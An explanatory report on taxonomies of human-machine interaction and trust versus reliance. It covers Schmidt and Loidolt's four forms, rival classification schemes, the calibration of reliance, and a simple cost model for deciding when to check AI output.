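# Coordination, Collaboration, Cooperation and Social Partnership between People and Machines, and the Trust Each Allows

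## Four forms of interaction, and the difference between trust and reliance

Human-machine interaction is the field that studies how people and machines, such as vacuum robots and software agents, affect each other's actions. People have long treated machines as tools for reaching their own goals. Machines that learn from data and carry out long tasks without step-by-step orders fit this description less well, and the people who build, sell and study them have borrowed words from human working life to describe them, such as "collaborator", "teammate" and "partner".

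Companies now use these words to present their products. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) names Slackbot and Claude Tag as examples. Qadri and colleagues studied a similar agent, which a large technology company had placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 of its teams. The agent had its own account, as an employee would, and was instructed to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate and not merely as a tool. Qadri and colleagues also use the word "teammate", but make clear that they don't mean the agent is a person.

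The term "human-AI team" is hard to define precisely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by how the members of each team depended on one another, divided roles, led and communicated. They found five main types, all studied under one definition, and they point out that the usual definitions leave open what it means to share a goal with an AI. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that talk of teammates leads to bad design. He would instead speak of powerful tools, or "supertools", which keep control and responsibility with people.

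In *Interacting with Machines*, the philosophers Philipp Schmidt and Sophie Loidolt (2023) take up the same problem without settling on either word. They write that we expect at least some shared goals, respect for agreements, trustworthiness and the ability to do an agreed part of the work from a human partner. Anyone who calls a machine a partner may carry these expectations over without noticing, and some of them may make sense only between people. Schmidt and Loidolt therefore ask what kind of partnership each kind of interaction allows, and they answer through conceptual analysis. They also held unstructured interviews with engineers, a mathematician and a cognitive scientist in Darmstadt, but to find out which issues experts raise, not to test the scheme.

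### Two questions and four forms

The taxonomy is based on whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether people have fully described and anticipated the goals and tasks.

In *coordination*, human and machine pursue separate goals, and each takes the other's activity into account. People may have defined or predicted the machine's goal completely or only in part. Neither side needs detailed information about the other's goal, as long as each can detect what the other is doing. A robot vacuum that keeps its distance from a passing cat is an example.

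In *collaboration*, a human and a machine work towards a common goal that the human sets. The machine can adapt its responses to what the person does, but only within a range that its programmers laid out in advance.

In *cooperation*, as in collaboration, people set the common goal. The two differ in who decides how to reach it, because in cooperation people have not fully laid out or foreseen what the machine may do. Schmidt and Loidolt's example is face recognition by deep learning, in which a program extracts patterns from large amounts of data. The developer does not specify which features of a face matter, and the system derives them from pixels. People can measure how often it identifies the right face without understanding how it does so.

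*Social partnership* is acting together as people ordinarily do. It depends on what kind of beings the parties are, so the two questions alone cannot identify it. Two people may be social partners while they coordinate, collaborate or cooperate. Schmidt and Loidolt, borrowing a phrase from Immanuel Kant, say that each party must be one that the other can treat as an end in itself, and not only as a means to something else. Partners may sometimes use or even betray each other, but someone who never treats the other as more than an instrument is not a social partner. A user's feeling that a machine is a social partner does not make it one. Schmidt and Loidolt reserve this form for beings with phenomenal consciousness, meaning those that have experiences, and they expect no such machine in the foreseeable future.

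The word "partner" then has a trivial, a weak and a strong sense. Coordination involves partners only in the trivial sense, since each side merely has a part in an interaction that both shape. Collaboration and cooperation are weak partnerships, because the two sides have a common goal. Only social partnership is partnership in the strong sense, and Schmidt and Loidolt would also reserve "team" and "teammate" for it.

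### What counts as an agent

Interaction implies that both sides do something. Schmidt and Loidolt therefore use a broad notion of agency, in which an agent is a locus of control, meaning something that takes over control of some part of a situation. There are good reasons to reserve the word "action" for what someone does consciously and on purpose, but that definition would have settled their question in advance. Machines could not act, so they could only be tools, and tools cannot be partners.

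A hammer is not an agent, because it moves only under its user's control. A wind-up toy moves on its own, but it isn't an agent either, because it processes no information. Schmidt and Loidolt compare its movement to that of a thrown stone. An electric toy car programmed to steer one way or another in particular circumstances is an agent in a limited sense, because it operates by rules that it can fail to comply with. If the program requires a turn at the wall and the car drives into the wall, something has gone wrong by the program's standard, whereas no flight path is a mistake for a stone. Some philosophers count only systems that generate their own norms as agents, but Schmidt and Loidolt accept norms supplied by a programmer.

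Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and the more control a machine has, the less remains with the people around it. Interaction is the distribution of control among the agents in a situation, so driving in a nail is not an interaction between carpenter and hammer. In *Can machines be partners?*, a lecture notice, Loidolt and Schmidt (2023) likewise deny that simply using a device is interaction. Their threshold is deliberately low: a toy car meets it, though nobody would conclude that the car has intentions or feelings.

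### Reliability, reliance and trust

Schmidt and Loidolt also say which attitude fits each form of interaction, using a distinction that most philosophers of trust accept. It involves three terms that people treat as interchangeable in everyday speech.

Reliability is a property of the thing. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, adopts an international definition under which a thing is reliable if it does what its task requires "without failure" for a set period in stated conditions. Engineers can measure this once someone has specified what the thing must do. If a delivery robot completes 980 of 1,000 runs in a month on level, dry corridors, its success rate there is 98 per cent. That figure does not cover ramps or wet floors.

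Reliance is something a person does. According to Richard Holton, whose account is reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, to rely on something happening is to plan on it, which a person can do while having doubts. A nurse who sends a blood sample by robot is relying on the robot even if she would rather have carried it herself. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on the measures researchers use when people make decisions with AI advice, also allows that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Reliance is appropriate when it fits how reliable the machine is, but people can also rely heavily on an unreliable machine or ignore a good one.

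Trust is an attitude, and in the full sense it concerns another's good will and intentions. Schmidt and Loidolt contrast relying on a hammer with trusting a friend. Someone who relies on a hammer has hopes about its physical features, such as that it is heavy enough for the nail, that the head will stay on the handle and that the material will last. Someone who trusts a friend has beliefs about the friend's mind. They believe that the friend will not let them down, has stable intentions and will still care about what they agreed if new events force a change of priorities. In ordinary language we may also say that we trust a car or rely on a friend, but Schmidt and Loidolt consider the difference between the two attitudes uncontroversial.

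The idea that trust involves good will goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She distinguishes trust from reliance by whether a failure can be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray anyone.

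We can also rely on people without trusting them, so the difference between trust and reliance is not simply the difference between people and things. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust," and imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have to keep buying there, relying on the guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in profit.

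Philosophers broadly agree that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what the extra element is. Baier says it is a presumption of good will. Critics object that we seem to trust strangers without presuming their good will, and some theories look to moral integrity or self-interest instead. Other accounts don't separate trust from reliance, and treat trusting someone as simply judging the risk of relying on them to be low. Still, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes, many philosophers deny that a person who depends on a chair or on the weather is trusting it. An AI system built only to output probabilities may be reliable in the way a calculator is, but on the account in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), it could be neither honest nor dishonest, since honesty belongs with trust.

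Engineers often use "trust" more loosely. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they allow the agent to be a machine. A pilot can trust an autopilot in this sense without believing it has good will. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, the behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. They use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in the automation and what the automation can do. From here on, this report also uses the word for the match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is. Schmidt and Loidolt doubt that they can change the vocabulary of robotics, but they insist on distinguishing measuring a machine's performance from trusting a conscious being, and they recommend speaking of reliability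 for machines. Whether a machine could ever be a proper object of trust is also disputed.

### The four forms in a hospital

Schmidt and Loidolt's examples range from a virus scanner to a planetary rover. Taking an example of each form from a single hospital makes the differences easier to compare.

| Form and example | Shared goal | Who anticipates what | Attitude Schmidt and Loidolt recommend |
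| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination: a transport robot passes visitors in a corridor | None. The robot is delivering linen and the visitors are looking for a ward | The designer foresees that people will cross the robot's path. The robot's software predicts where a visitor will step, and the visitor expects the robot to slow down or stop | Reliability |
| Collaboration: a robot hands over surgical instruments in a fixed order | A completed operation. The surgical team sets the goal | The designer has laid out every handover. The surgeon knows which instrument comes next, and the robot's program registers when to release it | Reliability |
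| Cooperation: a learning system plans patient flow by methods it found itself | Shorter waits for beds. The hospital sets the goal | The designer and the bed manager know the goal but have not foreseen the methods. The system forecasts admissions and discharges | Reliability |
| Social partnership: two nurses care for a patient together | The patient's recovery. Both nurses have made the goal their own | Each nurse anticipates the other's next step and counts on her to adapt if something unforeseen happens | Trust |

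Every row involves anticipation, and in the first three the machine's software does some of it. Schmidt and Loidolt's second question concerns only what people have anticipated about the machine. For collaboration, the relevant people are the developers. The surgeon may not know how the robot's program works, but the interaction is still collaboration because the developers settled the range of things the robot can do when they designed it.

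"Reliability" in the last column means measuring how well the machine performs and relying on it to that extent. This is harder for the system that plans patient flow, since Schmidt and Loidolt concede that in cooperation there may be no criteria for reliability fixed beforehand. They still recommend objective, quantitative assessment. The nurses also need to be reliable. Each counts on the other's competence, and trust adds the expectation that the other means well by her and by their agreement.

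### The same words in other authors

From here on, this report uses the four terms in Schmidt and Loidolt's sense, but other work defines them differently, and rival taxonomies use other criteria. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021), on machines physically coupled to their users, warns that authors define these terms neither precisely nor uniformly. It then ranks collaboration above cooperation. In cooperation, the machine assists a person towards a common goal, and in collaboration the division of roles between them also shifts. For Schmidt and Loidolt, a change of roles does not by itself determine whether an interaction is collaboration or cooperation. It is collaboration if the designers laid out every possible change, and cooperation otherwise.

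"Cooperation" has other meanings too. In the tradition that *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) reviews, it includes managing interference between two agents that are active at once. This is close to what the robot and the visitors do in the corridor, and so to Schmidt and Loidolt's coordination. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (2025), a survey of work with language-processing systems, sorts cooperation by who takes responsibility for the final decision, which is a separate question from whether anyone foresaw the system's methods. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) defines collaboration as work towards shared goals and teaming as a "partnership" with a shared objective, so the two overlap almost entirely.

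Even the number of people involved can be hard to tell from the label. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full for *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*. The vocabulary of teams or collaboration appeared in 14 of the 27 papers that paired one person with one AI, and in 20 of the 23 about groups of human peers. Research on "human-AI teaming" includes both an endoscopist who reviews videos with AI support and a simulated intensive-care team that works with an AI agent, but only the intensive-care study offers direct evidence of how clinicians coordinate with one another.

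## Deciding which form an interaction takes

Schmidt and Loidolt's two questions for classifying an interaction are whether the machine shares a goal with the person and whether people have laid out in advance what the machine may do. These questions are easy to answer for some machines, but for others the answers depend on how one describes the goal and whose foresight counts.

### A virus scanner, an assembly robot and a software agent

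Schmidt and Loidolt describe a malware scanner that runs only while at least half of the computer's working memory is free. When the user needs the computer's full capacity, the scanner pauses or looks only for dangerous malware. If it needs more memory to analyse and quarantine something suspicious, it displays a request, and the user decides what to close.

Suppose the user is editing a film. Her goal is to finish it, and the scanner's is to detect malware. Because these goals differ, the interaction is coordination, whether or not anyone foresaw everything the scanner does.

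But she presumably installed the scanner because she wants a clean computer. Described at that level, the scanner serves a goal that she set and still holds. Since its programmers laid out what it may do, the interaction would be collaboration. Hughes and Habli likewise ask whether to look for a human-AI team's common goal in the single task or in the work of the whole team. The form of the interaction can also change within minutes. If the user closes her film so that the scanner can deal with a suspicious file, both are working to remove the same threat, and collaboration seems the better description until the file is gone.

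*A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2020) gives the assembly robot as an example. The robot picks up parts and puts them in place, while a person on the same line does a separate share of the work. Both contribute to one product, so they share a goal. If programmers specified every position and movement, the interaction is collaboration. However, the worker beside the robot probably did not set the goal. Schmidt and Loidolt write of "the human", but the designer, the employer and the worker may be three different people with different aims.

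A common product may not be enough for collaboration, either. In their fuller account, Schmidt and Loidolt add that the machine must detect the other agent and interpret her actions as efforts towards the shared goal, even when those efforts are counterproductive. A robot that repeats its cycle whether or not anyone is there does neither. It takes no account of the worker's activity, so it isn't coordinating with her, and on a strict reading it falls outside all four forms. The same condition raises a problem for their own example of cooperation, a face-recognition program, which can match faces without registering anything its user is doing.

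A user asks a software agent, in plain words, to find an hour next week when the user and four other people can meet, and to book a room. The agent can read calendars, send messages and make bookings. This is cooperation because the user set the goal and wants the result, and nobody has listed the steps.

The request doesn't state the whole goal, though. The user would object if the agent cancelled a colleague's medical appointment to free the hour, but she didn't think to say so. She has therefore left open part of what counts as success, as well as the method. The definition of cooperation covers only the open choice of method, because it assumes that the human has defined the common goal.

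Designers can also limit such an agent to, for example, reading calendars, proposing times and booking a room after the user confirms. They have then listed every type of action the agent can take, without foreseeing which one it will take at a given moment. Whether this is still cooperation depends on what it means to anticipate a machine's "range of possibilities", a phrase from Schmidt and Loidolt's definitions.

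The same agent coordinates with a colleague who has her own plans for the week and merely finds an invitation in her calendar. The four names therefore describe how a particular person and machine relate with regard to a given goal, and we cannot identify the form by looking only at the machine.

### What the two questions leave open

Two yes-or-no questions produce four combinations, but these do not correspond to the four forms.

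| | People have laid out what the machine may do | People have not fully laid it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate goals | Coordination | Coordination |
| Shared goal | Collaboration | Cooperation |

Social partnership has no cell, because it depends on what the parties are. Coordination fills two cells, which makes sense in a paper about partnership, since without a common goal there is not even a weak partnership, however the machine works. Calling both cases coordination is less helpful to someone who meets a robot in a corridor. If the robot follows a rule such as "stop for anything within a metre", she can learn the rule and engineers can test it directly. If the robot has learned its own way of weaving through a crowd, neither she nor the engineers have such a rule to go by.

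Social partnership is not a further stage that a machine reaches after coordination, collaboration and cooperation. Schmidt and Loidolt slightly encourage that reading when they write that cooperation goes beyond collaboration and may include coordinated and collaborative actions. But two nurses who follow a fixed checklist are social partners even though someone else has laid out everything they will do, and a machine doesn't become an end in itself by becoming harder to predict. Schmidt and Loidolt make a similar point about autonomy when they note that ants, snails and badgers keep themselves alive without human direction, which does not make them anyone's partners.

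Schmidt and Loidolt's question about anticipation also changes over their paper. They first ask whether people have fully described and anticipated the goals and tasks. Their definitions concern the range of possibilities in which the machine operates, and in the conclusion they ask whether humans defined the goal beforehand.

Face recognition shows that the wording matters. Its task, matching a face to an identity, is easy to describe in full, so by the opening question it would seem to be collaboration. The question in the conclusion cannot separate collaboration from cooperation, because the goal is fixed beforehand in both. Only the definitions make face recognition a case of cooperation, as Schmidt and Loidolt want. Even then, the "range of possibilities" must include how the machine gets from what it registers to what it does, and not just its outputs, because the developers know that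 the program will return one of the stored identities or none. Read in this way, the restricted scheduling agent is a case of cooperation too. This makes cooperation a very broad class, which contains both a program with a hidden method and a short list of outputs and an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

"Anticipated by humans" is also ambiguous about which humans. Schmidt and Loidolt require humans to "anticipate and program" the possibilities, and users rarely program anything, so a surgeon who doesn't know how her robot's program works is still collaborating with it. A bed manager who has worked with a self-taught planning system for two years may predict its suggestions better than its developers can, but the interaction is still cooperation because nobody specified those suggestions in advance.

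A user who learns that an interaction is collaboration can therefore conclude that someone could, at least in principle, tell her what the machine will do, though it may still surprise her. Schmidt and Loidolt write that people face uncertainties in both collaboration and cooperation that ordinary tools do not present.

Developers may write every rule of a chess program by hand and still be unable to foresee its moves. They have programmed its possibilities without fully anticipating them, so by the definitions this would be cooperation. Elsewhere, Schmidt and Loidolt identify cooperation by the machine's use of information that people did not provide during design and that it acquires by exploring data. A chess program that works only from handwritten rules acquires no such information, which suggests collaboration. The scheme works best for the machines Schmidt and Loidolt had in mind,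 where people either wrote a limited set of responses or let the system learn its own.

A more serious inconsistency concerns joint commitment, the bond between parties to a task that none may drop without answering to the others. Schmidt and Loidolt first deny that collaboration and cooperation with machines involve joint commitments, but in their closing account of collaboration they write that such commitments become necessary. The two statements are compatible only if the later one uses "commitment" in a weaker sense, in which the machine might store the agreed task and send a signal before abandoning it. They accept that commitment can be partly formalised, but expect a machine without experiences to imitate only its outward appearance. If collaboration required commitment in the full sense, no present machine would collaborate.

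### Sorting by space, dependence and control

Researchers who study factory robots often start with where and when people and robots work. Schmidtler and colleagues use four features: working time, workspace, aim and contact. As Onnasch and Roesler summarise the scheme, a person and a robot coexist if they are in the same place at the same time. If they also have the same aim, they cooperate, and if they also touch while they work, they collaborate. In *Optimizing Haptic Human-Robot Collaboration Considering Human Perception and Idiosyncrasies*, Schmidtler (2018) applies these features to robots that help people move objects, and defines haptic collaboration as joint work in the same place at the same time, with a common goal and direct physical contact.

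Onnasch and Roesler object that this scheme covers only industry and leaves out how autonomous the robot is. Their own taxonomy describes the setting, the robot and the team separately, and gives the person one of five roles. A supervisor monitors the robot and gives it instructions, while an operator controls it directly. A "collaborator" shares the robot's overall and intermediate goals and depends on what it does, like someone working on a heavy part that a robot holds and turns. A "cooperator" shares only the overall goal, and their tasks are strictly divided so that neither depends directly on the other. Their example is the person beside the pick-and-place robot. A bystander, such as a hospital visitor who meets a transport robot, shares only the space and needs to avoid a collision.

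In both schemes, collaboration is closer than cooperation. Swapping the two words would still not translate the schemes into Schmidt and Loidolt's terms, because how closely a person depends on a robot is independent of how far anyone has foreseen its behaviour. In their terms, the robot that turns the heavy part and the pick-and-place robot are both engaged in collaboration if programmers have specified every movement, and in cooperation if the robots have learned their own movements.

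Onnasch and Roesler rate a robot's autonomy as low, medium or high at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They use "autonomy" to mean how little human intervention the robot needs. A welding robot may need none for a whole shift while it repeats a movement that its programmer specified to the millimetre, so one cannot tell from a high rating whether anyone foresaw the robot's behaviour.

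The taxonomy was meant to make experiments comparable, and Onnasch and Roesler apply it to two that seem to conflict. In one, people found it easier to predict what a robot arm would do when it moved in a human-like way. In the other, people identified a robot's actions faster when it moved like a machine. Participants in both studies were bystanders watching a screen, but the first robot was an arm placing an object on a grid, while the second had a human-like torso and communicated through gestures. Onnasch and Roesler conclude that the results are therefore not comparable. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the results were known, and testing it would require an experiment that varied the robot's task as well as its movement.

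Physical closeness affects the risk of injury. In *Human Robot Collaboration*, McGirr, Jin and colleagues (2022) match each of their levels of interaction in manufacturing with appropriate safety measures. They also find the field's vocabulary ambiguous and confusing.

The taxonomy in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) has two axes, each with five levels. "Automation" concerns who does what, and "technical autonomy" concerns how independently the machine does its part. The taxonomy does not consider space or contact. Simmler and Frischknecht built it from a review of earlier schemes and wanted managers and lawyers to be able to use it without technical training.

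At the lowest level of automation, the machine suggests options and a person decides. At the next level, the machine acts only if a person approves. Above that, it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and at a higher level still, it acts and informs a person afterwards. At the highest level, it acts without informing anyone.

The level of autonomy depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can a user or observer trace how the system gets from input to output?
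- Does the same input always lead to the same output?
- Can the system learn from its experience?
- Can it expand its original input, for instance by drawing on other systems?

A simple calculator has the lowest level of autonomy, because anyone can trace its steps and the same input always gives the same output. At level two, the output is still predictable from past runs with the same input, but nobody can fully trace the steps. At level three, the same input can give different outputs, perhaps because programmers built in some chance. Systems at level four also learn, and those at level five can also collect new data from outside. Two self-driving cars may both be fully automated, since neither needs a driver, but differ in autonomy. One may always respond to the same information in the same way, while the other learns and exchanges data with other systems.

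This divides what Schmidt and Loidolt group together as cooperation. A face-recognition program that stopped learning after its training will normally give the same answer for the same photograph, though nobody can trace how, and so belongs at level two. If it kept learning in use, it would belong at level four. The difference matters to anyone relying on a test result, because last year's result may no longer hold for a program that has changed since.

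The automation axis is just as useful for the scheduling agent. The agent might propose times, book a room after the user approves, or book the room and then tell the user. All of these are cooperation, but only an agent that waits for approval lets the user stop a bad booking before it takes effect.

The scheme also has gaps. Its levels of autonomy are cumulative, so every system at level five must also be able to learn. An agent that searches the web but whose underlying model no longer changes is open to new data but not adaptable in this sense, so no level fits it. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that their yes-or-no answers simplify properties that come in degrees. They also assume a joint task, so the scheme does not cover the visitor and the transport robot. They expect more automation to require more precautions, and more autonomy to require more monitoring, but they have not tested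 these links and propose them for future work.

### Five kinds of human-AI team

Hughes and Habli instead sorted existing experiments. They searched three databases for the phrase "human-AI team" in papers from before April 2025 and found 552 records. They then removed duplicates, papers that used the phrase without describing a team, papers about building AI systems, and papers with no experiment or no AI in the experiment. This left 54 studies in 53 papers.

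Hughes coded each study with a taxonomy that psychologists had developed for human teams. Studies belong to the same cluster if they match on dependence, leadership, communication and whether members could exchange roles. Hughes and Habli did not cluster by physical distance or the team's life span, because both proved hard to apply to AI.

| Cluster | Studies | How the team works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
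| AI Assistant | 18 | One person and one AI take turns in different roles, and the person decides | An AI suggests what an image shows, and a person makes the final choice |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit and share leadership | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer carry out reconnaissance |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI go back and forth in different roles, with one leader | A person and an AI handle different steps in a cooking game |
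| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI have the same role and share leadership | Both try to score goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share leadership | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

The five clusters contain 42 of the 54 studies. Four more form two pairs, and each of the remaining eight has a combination of features that no other study shares.

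Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer easily from one type of team to another. An AI assistant and a video game partner may each work with a single person, but they belong to clusters that differ on all four features. A finding about how two players share leadership when both can take the ball may be of little use where the human always makes the final decision. Reviews that pool results from all human-AI teams can hide such differences. To make them visible, Hughes and Habli offer a checklist of twelve questions for future studies, covering topics such as the team's goal, its members' roles and who leads.

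Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on differences in how the teams were organised. They did not compare the experiments' results, so some findings may still hold across clusters. Their sample also leaves out work that uses only related phrases such as "human-autonomy teaming", and a single person did the coding, using categories that were designed for people and needed some reinterpretation.

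The word "team" may not suit all of these studies, even by the field's own standards. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 studies, or 46 per cent, would be excluded if a team required an AI that people perceive as a teammate and that has capabilities of its own. The whole AI Assistant cluster would be excluded, because the person there could do the task alone and keeps control throughout. In Schmidt and Loidolt's scheme, all five clusters would be collaboration or cooperation, since every team has a common goal. Which of the two applies depends on whether people laid out the AI's behaviour in advance, which Hughes and Habli did not code.

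### Using the schemes to decide how far to rely on a machine

A physician deciding how far to rely on a diagnostic program can use Schmidt and Loidolt's scheme to learn what kind of check to ask for. If people wrote all the program's rules, as in collaboration, experts can compare those rules with medical knowledge and test whether the program follows them. If the program developed its own method of deriving diagnoses from symptoms, as in cooperation, the physician depends much more on records of how often it has been right.

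Simmler and Frischknecht's axes draw a physician's attention to when she can step in. They contrast a program that suggests several diagnoses and leaves the choice to the physician with one that settles on a diagnosis and orders medication without human influence. An error in the first program's suggestions harms nobody until she acts on it. The axes also give her a reason to ask whether a program has kept learning since its last evaluation.

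She can use Hughes and Habli's clusters to choose which experiments to read. If the program advises and she decides, the studies of AI assistants match her case most closely, and results from shared leadership in a video game are at best indirect evidence.

The schemes based on space and contact are of little use to someone using a program, because the program has no body. They are more useful to a worker who holds a part while a robot turns it. She depends on the robot from second to second, and a fault can injure her before she has time to react. But a worker beside a pick-and-place robot may have time to notice a missing part and fetch another.

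A machine's position in these schemes doesn't show how often it is wrong, so two diagnostic programs could receive the same classification in all of them even if one missed twice as many tumours as the other. To choose between the programs, the physician needs to know how often each has been wrong about patients like hers.

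## How much reliance the evidence supports

A physician deciding how far to rely on a diagnostic program has to consider how often it is wrong, how much harm a missed tumour does, how many of the program's mistakes she would notice if she checked, and how long checking takes. An error rate of one in fifty may be acceptable for sorting a hospital's post but far too high for reading scans without a second look.

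### Calibration

People over-rely on a machine when they rely on it more than its reliability warrants, and under-rely when they rely on it less. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

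More trust might have helped in the mills, but it would have made matters worse on the ship. Raising trust therefore helps only people who have been relying on a machine too little. A friendly manner or a confident tone can raise trust without making the machine any more reliable.

A person's trust in a machine can also be right on average but wrong in most particular cases. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A physician's trust has low resolution if she trusts a program that misses 10 per cent of tumours almost as much as one that misses 1 per cent. "Specificity" is how closely trust matches the machine's capability in a particular function or at a particular time. If a program is good at finding fractures but poor at finding tumours, she should rely on it only for fractures, and she should reconsider when the hospital replaces the scanner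 that supplies its images.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the evidence a person can have about a machine into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record of achieving the user's goals. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether its current use matches their intent.

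For a pump that delivers a drug at a set rate, the service log is evidence of performance, the dosing rule in the software is evidence of process, and the manual, which states that the manufacturer built the pump for adults, is evidence of purpose. A nurse who wants to use the pump for a newborn may find nothing wrong with the log or the rule, but the manual gives her a reason to doubt that either applies to newborns.

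People can also use one of the three kinds of evidence to draw conclusions about another. Someone who understands the dosing rule can predict what the pump will do at an untried rate. Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several kinds of evidence and fragile when it rests on one. If the nurse has only the log, she can't tell from a single unexplained failure whether a tube was blocked or the rule is faulty.

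Lee and See (2004) wrote mostly about automation whose rules engineers had set. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that present AI systems extend this research without invalidating it. The evidence of process has probably changed most, because a system that learns its method from data has no written rule to read.

The table below is an interpretation of how the three kinds of evidence relate to the four forms of interaction. Neither Lee and See nor Schmidt and Loidolt make this connection.

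| Form | Performance | Process | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | A visitor sees how the transport robot moves near her, and the hospital has its collision record | Engineers may know the robot's rules, but the visitor rarely does | She can often guess its errand, but its designers did not build it to serve her goal |
| Collaboration | Engineers can test each planned response | Designers wrote the rules, so experts can inspect them | Designers can state the tasks and conditions they had in mind |
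| Cooperation | The record of results is the main evidence | Developers know how they trained the system, but not fully what method it found | People know the goal, but the intended uses of a general agent may be so broad that they exclude little |
| Social partnership | A colleague has a record of past work | She can explain her reasons and the principles she keeps to | She has intentions of her own, including good or ill will |

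The last cell differs in kind from those above it. Lee and See match purpose in a machine with benevolence in a person, but a pump's purpose belongs to its manufacturer. Learning what a machine is for may give someone grounds to trust the people who built it, but it is not evidence that the machine means well.

### When a check is worth its cost

In cooperation, a person often has a record of results and little else, and has to decide whether to check each new result. Four quantities matter:

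- *p* is the failure rate, the share of results that are wrong.
- *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody catches.
- *d* is the share of failures that a check catches.
- *c* is the cost of one check.

Without a check, the expected loss per result is *p* × *L*. With a check, the person pays *c* every time and still loses *L* whenever a failure slips through, so the expected total is *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*. The second total is smaller than the first when

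*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an AI system drafts discharge letters for a hospital. Checking a letter takes a clerk 4 minutes and catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones, and a faulty letter that goes out takes 500 minutes of work to put right. The break-even failure rate is 4 / (0.8 × 500), or 1 per cent. If 3 per cent of letters are faulty, a 4-minute check saves 12 minutes on average, so the clerk should check. If only 0.2 per cent are faulty, a check saves less than a minute on average and isn't worth doing.

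*L* should be the extra loss from missing a failure, because a failure the clerk catches also takes time to repair. The rule also assumes that people can measure losses and checks on one scale and care only about the average. If a failure could kill someone, a hospital may reasonably insist on a check regardless of what the rule recommends.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a stronger check. One replaces *d* in *d* × *p* × *L* with the extra share of failures that the stronger check catches, then compares the result with the extra time it takes. If a second reader adds 6 minutes and raises the share caught from 80 to 95 per cent, the second reading is worthwhile only when more than 8 per cent of letters are faulty. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of this form for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another.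 In these chains, a check removes only errors from earlier steps, so even a perfect check achieves little if most errors arise afterwards.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, suggests that the work of checking AI output may limit its use more than the frequency of errors does. A person can check a date copied from a form in seconds, but checking a judgement may take nearly as long as making it, in which case the tool saves almost no time. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether the system can indicate when it is likely to be wrong and whether people can trace its citations, as well as how accurate it is.

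People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches a draft for an error and becomes more likely to find it the longer she looks, with diminishing returns. If she knows the true error rate and minimises total cost, she responds to a better AI by checking less. The work gets faster, but the share of all drafts that go out with an error stays the same, and falls only once the AI is so good that she stops checking. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and it holds only approximately if she stops at the first error she finds.

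Underestimating an AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average. A worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. If she thinks it errs ten times as often as it does, she loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs of nine figures each. The reviewer's instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes, which gives a break-even error rate of 4.5 per cent. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs at 2 per cent, and every figure in every brief from 10 per cent upwards. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent but the true rate was 30 per cent, it checked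 nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the instructions gave the true rate. The test shows how much damage a wrong value for *p* can cause even when the reasoning from it is sound, but it doesn't show what people would do, because it covered only one AI model that followed the times in its instructions.

The value of *L* depends on who bears the loss. If a faulty letter loses the hospital 500 minutes but the clerk only 50, her break-even rate is 10 per cent. At any failure rate between 1 and 10 per cent, she has reason to skip checks that the hospital would want. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict with a more general model, in which a worker chooses how often to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Her best choice is usually to hand over either every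 task or none. A tiny difference in how well two workers detect errors can therefore lead one to delegate and check, and the other to delegate without checking or to do the work by hand. The institution can end up worse off than before it had the AI, even if neither worker is lazy or misinformed.

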